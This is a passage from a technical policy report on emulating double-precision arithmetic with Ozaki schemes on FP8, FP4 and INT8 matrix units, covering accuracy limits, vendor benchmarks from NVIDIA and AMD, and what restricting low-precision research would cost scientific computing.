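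To find that number, the program multiplies each remainder by a weight from a table and adds the products. The weight for 19 is 5,796, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 19 and 0 when divided by 21 or 23. The weights for 21 and 23 are 2,185 and 1,197. The sum 18 × 5,796 + 15 × 2,185 + 4 × 1,197 is 141,891, and subtracting 9,177 fifteen times leaves 4,236.

However, −4,941 and 13,413 leave the same three remainders. The program can rule them out only if the answer is known in advance to lie between −4,588 and 4,588. If the true answer were 4,700, the method would return −4,477.

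For whole matrices, the steps are:

1. The program scales each row of A and each column of B by a power of two and drops any fractions, so that every entry is an integer of up to about 53 bits.
2. For each modulus, it takes the remainders of all the entries and multiplies the two matrices of remainders on the INT8 units.
3. It rebuilds each entry of the product from its remainders. The numbers are too long for FP64 at this stage, so the code uses pairs of FP64 numbers.
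4. It undoes the scaling.

The moduli start at 256, 255, 253 and 251, because signed remainders for moduli up to 256 fit into 8 bits. The product of sixteen such moduli is about 2¹²⁵, which is large enough for a sum of 16,000 products of 53-bit numbers. Scheme II therefore needs sixteen INT8 matrix products, compared with 28 or 36 in scheme I. Each extra modulus improves accuracy by allowing nearly 4 more bits for the integers in each matrix, but requires one more matrix product.

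Converting the matrices and rebuilding the result also take time, which matters most when the matrices are small. On NVIDIA's GH200, Ozaki and colleagues measured 80.2 trillion double-precision operations per second for emulation with 14 moduli on matrices with 16,384 rows, compared with 60.9 trillion for the chip's own FP64 units. With 2,048 rows, emulation reached 16.5 trillion and the FP64 units reached 56.9 trillion.

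Emulation also uses a lot of memory. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GEMMul8, an open-source version of scheme II from the Japanese research institute RIKEN. For matrices with 40,960 rows, the two inputs and the result take up 37.5 gigabytes. With 16 moduli, GEMMul8 needed another 83 gigabytes for its working data. The researchers work at AMD, which competes with NVIDIA but also sells chips that can run GEMMul8.

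### Moving to FP8 and FP4

NVIDIA has been cutting back INT8 as well as FP64. On Rubin, computing each double-precision product from 16 INT8 products would yield at most 16 trillion double-precision operations per second, half of what the chip's FP64 circuits can do. Researchers have therefore adapted both schemes to the floating-point formats that AI developers now prefer.

Scheme I was easy to adapt, because a slice can be stored in any small format. Mukunoki (2025), in *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic*, needed 11 FP8 slices for most matrix sizes and multiplied every pair, for a total of 121 products. Mukunoki also replaced the remaining FP64 operations, which cut the slices and add up the results, with integer instructions, so the method can run on a chip that has no double-precision circuits.

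Scheme II was harder to adapt to FP8, which can represent every whole number from −16 to 16 but skips some beyond that. The scheme's remainders therefore fit in FP8 only for moduli up to 32. All the usable moduli in that range multiply to less than 2⁴⁸, but double precision needs a product of about 2¹⁰⁷. Uchino and colleagues solved this by storing each remainder as two FP8 numbers. For example, 200 is stored as 13 and −8, because 16 × 13 − 8 = 200.

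Multiplying 16a + b by 16c + d would normally take four products: ac, ad, bc and bd. Karatsuba's method, an old trick for multiplying long numbers, needs only three, because

ad + bc = (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd.

A modulus that is a perfect square allows another shortcut. For 1,089 = 33², the program writes the two remainders being multiplied as 33a + b and 33c + d. Their product includes the term 33² × ac, which is a multiple of the modulus, so the program can ignore it and compute only the other three products. Twelve moduli with three FP8 products each are enough for double precision, or 36 products in all. At Rubin's peak FP8 rate, that would allow 486 trillion double-precision operations per second, before any overhead.

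In November 2026 NVIDIA reported up to 175 trillion double-precision operations per second on Rubin with its own version of scheme II in cuBLAS. NVIDIA says this version runs on integer Tensor Cores, but Rubin's listed INT8 rate is far too low to reach that speed. According to an AI-generated summary at the top of NVIDIA's announcement, Rubin has a new number format, TI16, that speeds up both schemes. If that is right, NVIDIA has put circuits on an AI chip that help with double-precision work.

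FP4 has only 15 values: 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. Doubling them gives whole numbers up to 12, but 5, 7, 9, 10 and 11 are missing. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (Hayashi, Hoshino and colleagues, 2026) fills these gaps by writing every integer in base 13 with the doubled FP4 values as digits, so 5 becomes 13 − 8 and 200 becomes 1 × 169 + 3 × 13 − 8.

With FP4, scheme I takes 225 products and scheme II takes 75, using 19 moduli. The team estimates that the FP4 version of scheme II matches the speed of the FP8 version when FP4 runs about 1.9 times as fast as FP8. On NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 workstation card, where FP4 is twice as fast, their program was competitive with GEMMul8's FP8 version and was faster on matrices with 16,384 rows. The advantage could be larger on a B300, where FP4 is about three times as fast as FP8, but they didn't test one.

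### Where accuracy is lost

The low-precision multiplications in both schemes are exact. Most of the error comes from the scaling at the start, which gives all the numbers in a row or column the same exponent.

Suppose the row is (2⁶⁰, 1) and the column is (2⁻⁶⁰, 1). Their product is 1 + 1 = 2, and FP64 computes this correctly because every number has its own exponent. A program using scheme II with 53-bit integers scales the row so that 2⁶⁰ fits, which leaves the 1 smaller than the last bit, so it becomes 0. The 2⁻⁶⁰ in the column becomes 0 for the same reason. The program then computes 2⁶⁰ × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0.

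Świrydowicz and colleagues ran a larger version of this test. They multiplied each column of a random matrix A by a random power of two, between 2⁻ᵐ and 2ᵐ, and divided the matching row of B by the same number, which leaves the exact product unchanged. The result from native FP64 didn't change either. Scheme II lost some accuracy even for modest m, and from about m = 34 the overall size of the result was wrong, even with 16 moduli. So a user can't choose the number of moduli once and rely on it for all data.

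Uchino and colleagues prove a limit on the error of scheme II, which makes it possible to estimate how many moduli a given pair of matrices needs. Their result covers the software's "accurate" mode, which uses an extra INT8 product to choose the scaling. The "fast" mode uses a quicker estimate instead. *Improved Scaling for Fast Mode of Ozaki Scheme II* (Kawakami and Takahashi, 2026) reports that multiplying both matrices by a constant could change the fast mode's accuracy. In some cases the result fell outside the range that the moduli cover, and the program returned a completely wrong number, as in the example with 4,700. The paper gives a corrected formula that takes no extra time.

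*A framework for trackable and modular rounding error analysis* (2026) gives an error bound for the original version of scheme I, which used FP64 numbers as slices. The bound shrinks with every slice. If the matrices have 1,024 rows, each extra slice makes the bound's main term about two million times smaller. The paper also shows why this may not make a whole program much more accurate. A solver that repeatedly subtracts such products from a matrix introduces rounding errors at every subtraction, even if the products are nearly exact.

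### How cuBLAS chooses the precision

Early emulation software left the number of slices to the user, who rarely had a way to know the right number. Schwarz and colleagues, who all work at NVIDIA, call that unsafe, and they built a system for cuBLAS that chooses automatically. It takes the following steps before each multiplication:

1. It scans both matrices for infinities and for the code that marks an invalid result. If it finds any, it uses native FP64.
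2. For each row and column, it adds the largest exponent in the row to the largest in the column, and subtracts the largest exponent among the products of matching entries. For the row (2⁶⁰, 1) and the column (2⁻⁶⁰, 1), this gives 60 + 0 − 0 = 60 extra bits.
3. It adds the highest such figure in the matrix to the usual 53 bits, plus one for safety. In the example, that makes 114 bits, or 15 slices.
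4. It estimates whether emulation with that many slices would be faster than native FP64, and uses whichever is faster.

Fifteen slices require 120 INT8 products. On a B200, these would take about as long as native FP64 even without the overhead, so emulation would not be faster. To save time in step 2, the library checks blocks of entries instead of every entry, which may overestimate the number of bits but can't underestimate it.

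Schwarz and colleagues tested the system on matrices that the numerical analyst James Demmel and colleagues had designed to expose this weakness. Without the fallback to FP64, emulation failed once the exponents varied widely enough, but with it the errors were as small as those of ordinary FP64 arithmetic. The checks took less than 10% of the running time. When the team factorized random matrices with the system, most of the multiplications needed only 8 or 9 slices.

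NVIDIA ran the tests itself, but the argument behind the guarantee is public and fairly simple. Under the guarantee, results are as accurate as FP64 results but may not match them digit for digit. Agullo and colleagues point out that emulation can differ from native FP64 in its rounding and in the range of numbers it can handle. The guarantee also depends on falling back to FP64 circuits for difficult cases. On a B300, a program whose data often triggered this fallback would spend much of its time running at 1.2 trillion operations per second.

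The system originally covered only scheme I. NVIDIA says the version with scheme II, released with CUDA 13.4.2, builds on it. That release also multiplies complex matrices using two real matrix products instead of the usual four. NVIDIA tested this on BerkeleyGW, a materials science program.

### Iterative refinement

Solving a system of equations Ax = b is different from multiplying matrices, because it is easy to check how good an answer is. *Iterative refinement* takes advantage of this by starting with a rough answer and correcting it:

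1. Factorize A into two triangular matrices, L and U, in low precision.
2. Use L and U to compute a first answer x.
3. Compute the residual r = b − Ax in double precision.
4. Use L and U again to find a correction d that roughly satisfies Ad = r.
5. Replace x with x + d, and go back to step 3 until the residual is small enough.

Solving 3.1416x = 1 shows how this works. Suppose the low-precision step gives 1/3.1416 as about 0.3. The first answer is then 0.3, and the residual is 1 − 3.1416 × 0.3 = 0.0575. Multiplying the residual by 0.3 gives a correction of 0.0173, so the new answer is 0.3173. Another round gives 0.31825, and the true value is 0.31831. Each round makes the error about 17 times smaller, even though every round uses the same rough inverse.

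With n equations, the factorization takes about 2n³/3 operations and each residual about 2n². For n = 100,000, the factorization takes over 30,000 times as many operations as a residual, so computing residuals on slow FP64 circuits adds little to the total time.

The simple version fails if the matrix is too sensitive. The usual measure of sensitivity is the *condition number*, the factor by which solving the equations can magnify small relative errors in the data. If the factorization uses FP16, which has 11 significant bits, the condition number should be well below about 2,000. In 2017, Erin Carson and Nicholas Higham extended the method to much more sensitive matrices by finding the correction in step 4 with GMRES, an iterative solver, and using L and U to speed up GMRES.

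Dongarra and Luszczek (2025), in *HPL-MxP Benchmark*, describe a test for supercomputers based on this method. The older HPL benchmark, which supplies the rankings in the TOP500 list of supercomputers, requires 64-bit arithmetic throughout. HPL-MxP allows a low-precision factorization as long as the final answer is as accurate as HPL demands. A run counts only if GMRES needs at most 50 iterations and

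‖Ax − b‖ / ((‖A‖ ‖x‖ + ‖b‖) · n · ε) < 16,

where ε is 2⁻⁵³ and the double bars measure the size of a matrix or vector. The score is the number of operations that HPL would count for the same problem, divided by the total time, including the refinement.

Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer without GPUs, scored a billion billion operations per second on HPL-MxP and just over 0.4 billion billion on HPL. Machines with GPUs have since come close to 10 billion billion on HPL-MxP. The HPL-MxP scores show what is possible with a well-behaved dense matrix, because the benchmark's rules call for one that the program can factorize without reordering its rows. In Dongarra and Luszczek's tests on ordinary random matrices, skipping the reordering made the errors at least 100 times larger, and sometimes 100,000 times larger.

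### Who developed the methods, and whether AI has gained from them

Most of this research came from people who wanted more accurate arithmetic, not better AI. James Wilkinson analysed iterative refinement in the 1960s as a way to gain a few extra digits. In 2006 Julie Langou and colleagues used it to save time, by doing the factorization in lower precision and then recovering the lost digits. However, an AI programme of the US Air Force helped fund the HPL-MxP paper.

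Ozaki published scheme I in 2012 with Takeshi Ogita, Shin'ichi Oishi and Siegfried Rump, years before GPUs had matrix units for AI. Daichi Mukunoki and colleagues adapted it to 16-bit Tensor Cores in 2020, and Hiroyuki Ootomo, Ozaki and Rio Yokota adapted it to INT8 in 2024. Ootomo now works at NVIDIA. Ozaki and two researchers at RIKEN developed scheme II with Japanese public funding, and NVIDIA added it to cuBLAS about a year and a half later. Researchers at universities in Nagoya and Tsukuba produced the FP4 version and the correction to the fast mode.

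Both schemes run on hardware built for AI, but nobody seems to have reported using either to train or run an AI model. This is unsurprising, since neural networks don't need 53 significant bits. The nearest thing to an exception is work by Hayashi and colleagues, who can reproduce an INT8 matrix product exactly with nine FP4 products. Judging by peak rates, this would be about ten times as fast on a B300 as using the chip's own INT8 units. Someone with an AI model stored in INT8 could use this method, though converting the model to FP8 or FP4 would probably be easier.

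Emulation makes scientists more dependent on the kernels AI developers use. A chemist's double-precision matrix products used to run on FP64 circuits that AI hardly uses. With emulation, most of the time for a large product goes to 8-bit matrix multiplication, so a restriction on improving those kernels would hold back the chemist too. If inspectors used the limits on numerical precision in MIRI's November agreement to switch off the low-precision matrix units, a scientist with a B300 would be left with its FP64 circuits, which perform 1.2 trillion operations per second.

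## How much scientific computing can run on hardware designed for AI

Emulation makes large double-precision matrix products fast on a chip like the B300. But scientific programs also do a lot of double-precision arithmetic that isn't matrix multiplication. In 2026, NVIDIA, AMD and the director of a Japanese supercomputing centre gave very different accounts of how much of this arithmetic AI chips can handle, and all three have an interest in the answer.

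### What the newest chips offer

The table gives the vendors' peak rates in trillions of operations per second, and memory bandwidth in trillions of bytes per second. The low-precision rates are for FP8, except the MI430X's, which is for FP4. The last column is the FP64 rate divided by the bandwidth, which is the number of operations per byte at which the roofline limit changes from bandwidth to arithmetic.

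| Chip | Native FP64 | Low precision | Bandwidth | FP64 operations per byte at the crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA B200 | 37 | 4,500 | 8 | 4.6 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 1.2 | 4,500 | 8 | 0.15 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 33 | 17,500 | 19.2 | 1.7 |
| AMD MI355X | 78.6 | 5,000 | 8 | 9.8 |
| AMD MI455X | 5 | – | 23.3 | 0.2 |
| AMD MI430X | 288 | 9,200 (FP4) | 23.3 | 12.4 |

NVIDIA published the Rubin figures recently. In October, Amir (2026) reported in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* that the company had lowered its bandwidth targets. The figure for each GPU fell from 22 to 19.2 trillion bytes per second, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*. Most published analyses still use the older figure.

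AMD has cut FP64 on its AI chips too. The MI455X, which AMD designed for frontier AI, has about a sixteenth of the MI355X's FP64 speed. AMD is preparing a separate chip for scientists, the MI430X, due in 2027. AMD projects it will be 8.7 times as fast as Rubin in FP64, but its FP4 rate is only about a quarter of Rubin's. A computing centre that wants to run both simulations and AI has to decide which matters more.

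The loss of FP64 can slow even programs that don't use matrix multiplication. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives the example of a stencil that does 0.5 operations for each byte it moves. The B300's memory delivers 8 trillion bytes per second, enough for 0.5 × 8 = 4 trillion operations per second, but the chip's FP64 circuits can do only about 1.3 trillion (NVIDIA's data sheet also gives 1.2, the figure in the table). The stencil therefore runs at about a third of the speed that the memory allows. On the older B200, which has the same bandwidth, it would reach the full 4 trillion.

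The B300 is an extreme case, though. By the same calculation, Rubin could reach 9.6 trillion operations per second on this stencil, limited by bandwidth. Even the MI455X, at 5 trillion, would be faster than a B200.

### Matsuoka's case for FP8

Satoshi Matsuoka directs the supercomputing centre at RIKEN, which helped develop Ozaki scheme II. The title of his paper is much bolder than its claim. For kernels dominated by matrix work, Matsuoka calls FP8 emulation a "candidate dominant multiplication substrate", meaning the FP8 units might do most of the multiplying. The chip would still need integer instructions, 32-bit arithmetic for adding up long lists, and some native FP64 for numbers that emulation can't handle.

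The argument starts with Scheme II, which uses FP8 matrix instructions to compute a double-precision matrix product. Other common kernels, such as stencils, Fourier transforms and sparse products, can be written as matrix products. Equation solvers combine these kernels, and whole applications combine solvers. If emulation works for all of these kernels, it should work for the applications too.

Writing a stencil as a matrix product is easier than it sounds. Suppose each new value is the left neighbour minus twice the point itself plus the right neighbour. A program can update four points at once by multiplying the six old values it needs by this matrix:

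| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

Half of the multiplications are by zero, which would be wasteful on slow FP64 circuits, but the FP8 units have speed to spare. With 12 moduli, Matsuoka counts 37 FP8 products for each double-precision one, three for each modulus and one to find the scaling. At 5,000 trillion FP8 operations per second, the rate Matsuoka uses for the B300, that allows 135 trillion double-precision operations per second, and the stencil needs only 4 trillion.

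The list of kernels comes from the "Berkeley dwarfs", a catalogue of recurring patterns in scientific programs. Matsuoka accepts that the catalogue is a rule of thumb and that the argument isn't a proof about all scientific computing. For the argument to hold, the kernels also have to convert numbers to remainders and back in fast on-chip memory, because writing all the remainders to main memory would use up the bandwidth that emulation is supposed to free. They have to convert some numbers while multiplying others, and the numbers mustn't vary too widely in size.

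Early versions of the paper counted the FP8 multiplications, the extra memory traffic and the work of rebuilding each result, but left out an important step, preparing the inputs. Three reviewers at NVIDIA (Bayraktar, Gunnels and Caday) pointed out that the chip must first scale and round every input and find its remainder for every modulus, and that ordinary integer circuits do this work, not the matrix units.

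Conversion hardly matters in a product of two matrices with 8,192 rows, because the program uses each converted number 8,192 times, but when it multiplies a matrix by a single vector, it uses each matrix entry only once. The reviewers estimated that emulation would match the B300's weak FP64 circuits on a matrix-vector product only if conversion took fewer than about seven integer instructions per modulus. With 12 moduli, that limit is about 84 instructions to prepare each number for one multiplication and one addition.

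Matsuoka added the missing overhead in later versions. With NVIDIA's present conversion code, those versions return products of a matrix and a single vector, sparse or dense, to the FP64 circuits and project smaller gains for stencils. This may not slow sparse products much, because bandwidth limits them to about 1.3 trillion operations per second, as on the B200, and the B300's FP64 circuits can do roughly that many.

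A program that multiplies the same sparse matrix by many vectors could instead convert the matrix once and keep the remainders. But the remainders take up nearly three times as much space as the original values, so unless they fit in a cache, the program would have to read the extra data every time.

Three-dimensional Fourier transforms, which ABINIT and similar materials programs perform repeatedly, are a more serious exception. A grid with 1,024 points on each side holds 17 gigabytes of complex numbers. The program transforms the grid along each of its three directions, and if it reads and writes the grid once per direction, a B300 needs at least 12.9 milliseconds to move the data. Matsuoka estimates that the transform would take 63 to 87 milliseconds with emulation, mostly because the integer circuits take a long time to rebuild the outputs. That would still be 1.3 to 1.9 times as fast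 as using the B300's FP64 circuits, but a B200 has the same bandwidth and enough FP64 to come close to 12.9 milliseconds without emulation.

Matsuoka proposes changing the chip to address this. Restoring the INT8 units that NVIDIA cut back after the B200, and adding circuits that convert numbers as they arrive from memory, would reduce the transform's running time to 16–23.5 milliseconds. Circuits that take remainders at the output of the matrix units would reduce it to 12.9–15 milliseconds.

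The other exception Matsuoka concedes is the large dense matrix product, which is what emulation does best. Conversion limits its speed to about half of the theoretical maximum, or roughly 235 trillion operations per second on Rubin, which is still seven times the chip's native rate.

These figures are projections from a model, and Matsuoka has left most of the measurements to a later paper. The projections have already changed a lot. Until July 2026, the paper put Rubin's FP8 rate at 4,000 trillion operations per second, based on unofficial compilations. Switching to NVIDIA's official figure of 17,500 trillion raised the projected limit on emulated speed from 108 trillion to 473 trillion operations per second. The model is most convincing where the margin is large, as with big matrix products. It is more of a research plan for stencils, where the gain depends on conversion code that nobody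 has yet tuned for the purpose.

### What NVIDIA measured

NVIDIA's evidence from November 2026 covers two programs that already spend much of their time multiplying matrices. They are CCSD, a common form of the coupled-cluster method in quantum chemistry, and the materials program BerkeleyGW. NVIDIA gives the following speedups for emulation over native FP64 on Vera Rubin and on the GB200, which contains B200-generation GPUs.

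| | Vera Rubin | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Double-precision matrix product alone | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| Whole CCSD calculation | 2 | 1.4 |
| Whole CCSD calculation, mixed precision | 5 | 3.5 |
| BerkeleyGW, relative to native ZGEMM | 6.6 | 3.9 |

Emulation speeds up only the matrix products, so the whole chemistry calculation gains much less than they do. If matrix products take a fraction p of the running time and become 5.5 times as fast, the new running time is 1 − p + p/5.5 of the old one. For the program to run twice as fast, p must be about 0.61. The same calculation for the GB200 gives 0.38. The true fractions are probably higher, because many products in a real program are smaller than those in a benchmark and gain less.

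The fivefold speedup in mixed precision comes partly from emulation and partly from chemists' knowledge of which parts of the calculation can be done with fewer digits.

The BerkeleyGW figures are harder to interpret because NVIDIA describes the CCSD speedups as end-to-end but compares BerkeleyGW with "native ZGEMM", the complex matrix multiplication routine. For the whole program to run 6.6 times as fast, ZGEMM would have to account for at least 85% of the original running time, even if emulation cut the time spent on multiplication to zero. It therefore seems safer to treat 6.6 as the speedup for matrix multiplication alone.

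### AMD's reply

AMD's engineers replied the same month in the study of emulation by Świrydowicz and colleagues. *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC* (Kampman, 2026) describes how the company made the same case at the SC26 supercomputing conference, where it was promoting the MI430X.

The engineers ran 47 configurations of 11 applications and benchmarks on AMD's MI350-series GPUs, measuring the speed and operations per byte of 131 kernels. The programs simulate neutrons in reactors, heat conduction, gas flow and molecular motion, among other things. Only one of the eleven, apparently AMD's version of the HPL benchmark, is dominated by double-precision matrix multiplication. The engineers conclude from this that emulation suits less than 10% of high-performance computing.

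The 9% figure is one program out of eleven on a list that AMD's engineers chose, and it doesn't measure how much computer time each kind of program uses. One of the eleven only measures memory bandwidth, so it could never have counted in favour of emulation. The list has no quantum chemistry and no program like ABINIT, VASP or MuST, so a centre with many materials scientists would get a much higher figure. Still, the list covers a good deal of ordinary engineering and physics, and it is fair evidence that large matrix products are rare in that kind of work.

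Even dense linear algebra often takes a form that matrix units can't speed up. *Compute System Organization for High Frequency High Order Wavefront Sensing and Control* (Lyu, Manjarekar and Bleier, 2026) models the software that would keep a planned space telescope's mirrors adjusted while it looks for planets. The two slowest kernels mostly multiply a huge matrix by a single vector, and memory bandwidth limits both on an H100.

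NVIDIA and others often argue that bandwidth limits most scientific programs, so a chip needs less FP64. AMD's engineers answer that the limit depends on the chip. Using the old bandwidth figure for Rubin, they estimate that about 50 of their 131 kernels would change from bandwidth-limited on the MI355X to arithmetic-limited on Rubin. They estimate that about 100 would become arithmetic-limited on AMD's own MI455X.

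A kernel can cross this line and still run faster on Rubin than on an MI355X. For a kernel that does 2 operations per byte, bandwidth limits the MI355X to 16 trillion operations per second, while arithmetic limits Rubin to 33 trillion, which is twice as fast. At peak rates, Rubin is slower than the MI355X only for kernels that do more than about 4 operations per byte, so the count of 50 overstates the harm. The MI455X is slower than the MI355X above about 0.6 operations per byte, so many more kernels would run slower on it.

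### The price of emulating a matrix product

AMD's engineers also timed RIKEN's GEMMul8 on three chips. The table gives trillions of double-precision operations per second for square matrices. GEMMul8 emulated double precision using INT8 with 16 moduli on the first two chips, and FP8 with 12 moduli on the GB300, which contains B300 GPUs.

| Rows | MI355X native | MI355X emulated | B200 native | B200 emulated | GB300 native | GB300 emulated |
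|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 9.6 | 1.0 | 11.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1,024 | 38.3 | 6.7 | 27.1 | 7.7 | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| 4,096 | 65.5 | 66.2 | 35.2 | 73.8 | 1.1 | 30.8 |
| 16,384 | 69.1 | 123.9 | 35.9 | 131.1 | 1.1 | 63.8 |
| 32,768 | 66.3 | 134.4 | 36.1 | 126.6 | 1.1 | 74.2 |

On the MI355X and B200, emulation runs at about a tenth of native speed for matrices with 512 rows. It matches native speed at around 4,000 rows on the MI355X and a little over 2,000 on the B200. The chemistry and alloy calculations described earlier use matrices with more than 30,000 rows, which is large enough to avoid this slowdown. Emulation can still slow sparse direct solvers, because most of their dense blocks are small.

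Emulation also loses more speed than the native routine when a matrix doesn't divide evenly into tiles. With 4,097 rows instead of 4,096, the last row needs an extra set of tiles. The native routine on the MI355X loses less than 5% of its speed, whereas emulation can lose more than 25%, because each of its 12 or 16 products has to process the extra tiles.

On the GB300, emulation is up to 67 times as fast as native FP64 with these settings, mainly because native FP64 is so slow. The study's theoretical limit of 641 times is about six times too high, because the calculation uses the FP8 rate for matrices with many zeros and counts 12 FP8 products when the method needs 36. The correct limit is a little over 100 times, so GEMMul8 is fairly close to it for large matrices.

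Emulation also uses more memory. With INT8, the matrices and working data together take 2.6 to 3.1 times as much memory as a native product, and a B200 ran out of memory on matrices with 40,960 rows. A B300 owner would want the FP8 version, which needs nearly twice as much working data as INT8, bringing the total to about five times the native figure for the largest matrices in the table. Converting the numbers in on-chip memory, as Matsuoka proposes, would avoid most of this storage, so the problem may lie more with today's software than with the method.

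AMD's accuracy test, in which scheme II gave inaccurate results on numbers of widely varying size, has a similar limitation. The engineers ran GEMMul8 with a fixed number of moduli and didn't test NVIDIA's cuBLAS, which falls back to native FP64 for such data.

One of the study's findings favours emulation. The engineers multiplied the same matrices on all three chips, one from AMD and two from NVIDIA, and each emulation setting gave results that were identical to the last bit on every chip. The native FP64 results differed between chips, and the differences grew with the condition number of the matrices.

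The result of an ordinary floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. In FP64, (2⁶⁰ + 1) − 2⁶⁰ gives 0 because the 1 is lost to rounding, but (2⁶⁰ − 2⁶⁰) + 1 gives 1. Different chips add in different orders, so their answers can differ. The small products inside emulation are exact, so the order makes no difference and the answers match. Matching answers can still be wrong, as the engineers point out, but they would be very useful to anyone moving a program to a new machine. The CLM-JAX team had to compare 45 pairs of runs to tell programming errors from rounding, and exact agreement in the matrix products would remove one source of doubt in programs that rely on them.

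### A test on a real alloy calculation

Liu and colleagues work at academic computing centres in Texas and Pennsylvania rather than for a chipmaker, though NVIDIA gave them access to the GB200 machine they used. Most of the work in their alloy calculation is inverting a complex-valued matrix with 33,750 rows, once for each of about 30 energies. They varied the precision of the emulation and compared the results with native FP64.

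With 16 moduli, the largest error was about 10⁻¹⁰ per cent in the Green function, which the program uses to calculate where the electrons are. Liu and colleagues consider an error of this size to be normal variation between compilers or machines. The high-precision settings made the inversion about 1.7 times as fast as native FP64. AMD's engineers measured a 3.5-fold speedup for individual matrix products of about this size on a B200. The inversion probably gains less because it also includes steps that aren't large matrix products.

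With NVIDIA's own emulation at its lowest setting, 31 bits, the electron density never converged to the required accuracy. The total energy still matched the FP64 result in every digit that Liu and colleagues printed, so checking only the energy would not have revealed the failure. In this kind of theory, a small error in the density affects the energy only through its square, so a density error of one part in a thousand changes the energy by something like one part in a million.

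This is only one program, and it is a favourable test case because its matrices are large and its method smooths out many errors. It is still better evidence than either vendor provides that existing code can use AI hardware without giving up double-precision accuracy.

### What this means for a restriction

If a restriction covered research on low-precision matrix multiplication, chemists and materials scientists who use large matrices would lose the most. How much other scientists would lose depends on which chips their centres buy. On an MI430X, a stencil program can use native FP64 and run as fast as the memory allows, so it doesn't need FP8 research. On a B300, the same program would run at about a third of that speed until somebody wrote a good FP8 stencil kernel. An official would probably find that kernel hard to tell from AI work, because it would use the same matrix instructions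 and the same techniques for keeping data on the chip.

The share of scientific computing that relies on matrix multiplication, as AI does, may therefore be small today, perhaps not far above AMD's 10% in some centres. It could still grow without any scientist changing fields, because each purchase of chips with little FP64 capacity means more programs need software to adapt AI hardware. Governments are buying machines with strong FP64 as well as machines with little, so the outcome isn't settled.

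Some of the adaptation would require changes to the hardware, and both versions of MIRI's Article VIII also cover chip design. Matsuoka's conversion circuits would help Fourier transforms and do little for a language model, but they would be part of an AI chip. Restoring the INT8 units would speed up AI models that use INT8. A freeze on chip design would also leave each centre with the balance of FP64 and bandwidth it had already bought, and owners of B300s would depend on emulation software for as long as the freeze lasted.

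## What graphics shares with machine learning

Games, films and design programs also use GPUs, and the first researchers to use these chips for general computing could program them only through drawing commands. Graphics software now uses a good deal of AI. In some new games, neural networks produce most of the pixels a player sees. These networks run on the same kind of matrix units that chemists use for emulation.

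### From shaders to CUDA

Early graphics chips offered a fixed set of drawing effects. From about 2001, with chips such as NVIDIA's GeForce 3, programmers could write their own *shaders*, small programs that the chip runs for every pixel or for every corner of a triangle. Researchers soon used shaders to calculate things other than colours. To add two matrices, they stored the entries of each as the colours of a texture, an image that games normally wrap around objects. The chip then drew a rectangle with one pixel per entry. The shader for each pixel read the two matching entries and output their sum as a colour, so the finished image contained the summed matrix. For a matrix product, the shader for the pixel in row i and column j read row i of one texture and column j of the other.

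Even experts in graphics found this awkward. *Brook for GPUs* (Buck, Foley and colleagues, 2004) presented a version of the language C that hid the textures and triangles. The programmer wrote a function, and Brook's compiler turned it into a shader that the chip applied to every element of a list. The Stanford team tested Brook on two BLAS routines, a Fourier transform, ray tracing and image segmentation. The Brook programs ran roughly as fast as handwritten GPU code and up to seven times as fast as CPU versions.

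Ian Buck then joined NVIDIA and helped create CUDA. NVIDIA dates CUDA to its GeForce 8800 GTX card of 2006 and released the programming toolkit in 2007. Shaders and CUDA kernels have run on the same processing units ever since.

### One frame of a basketball game

DLSS is NVIDIA's family of neural networks for games, and NVIDIA counted more than 750 games that used it by March 2026. The newest member, DLSS 5, appeared in September in the basketball game NBA 2K27. With all the features of NVIDIA's 4K demonstration switched on, a frame takes roughly this path:

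1. *Rendering.* The game engine draws the scene at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a quarter of the number on a 4K screen. It also records how far each pixel has moved since the last frame.
2. *Upscaling.* A network combines this frame with information from earlier ones to make a 4K image.
3. *Lighting and materials.* DLSS 5 adds details such as light passing through ears and hair. NVIDIA's *DLSS 5* lists the model's inputs as the rendered frame, the motion data, information carried over from earlier frames, and settings chosen by the game's artists.
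4. *Extra frames.* Another network takes two successive frames and draws five more to go between them. One half of the network runs once per pair, and a much smaller half runs once for each new frame.
5. *Display.* Circuits in the card space the frames evenly in time.

(NVIDIA calls DLSS 5 the final rendering stage, so it presumably comes after upscaling and before the extra frames.)

The engine draws a quarter of the pixels in one of every six frames, or one pixel in 24. NVIDIA advertises up to 370 frames per second this way on its RTX 5090 card. TechSpot's *This Is How DLSS 5 Actually Performs (According to Nvidia)* divides that figure by six and concludes that the engine renders only about 62 frames per second.

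The networks have only a few milliseconds to run, so kernel engineering matters a great deal. For DLSS 4, NVIDIA switched to a transformer for cleaning up ray-traced images. It does four times as much computation as the previous network in a similar time. NVIDIA achieved this by designing the network together with its CUDA kernels, keeping data on the chip, using FP8 to both train and run the network, and improving the compiler and libraries. Barnett's list of innovations behind frontier AI includes several similar methods.

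DLSS 5 moves games closer to mainstream AI. Earlier versions mostly estimated the picture that the engine would have drawn with more time. DLSS 5 is a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, and it adds detail that the engine can't draw at all. Some research systems use a video model to redraw the engine's rough output. *Matrix-Game 4.0* (2026) describes one such system and mentions another, AlayaRenderer-Flash, which produces 31.5 frames per second at 832 by 448 pixels on an H200, a data-centre GPU. A 4K frame has 22 times as many pixels.

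### Matrix units for any shader

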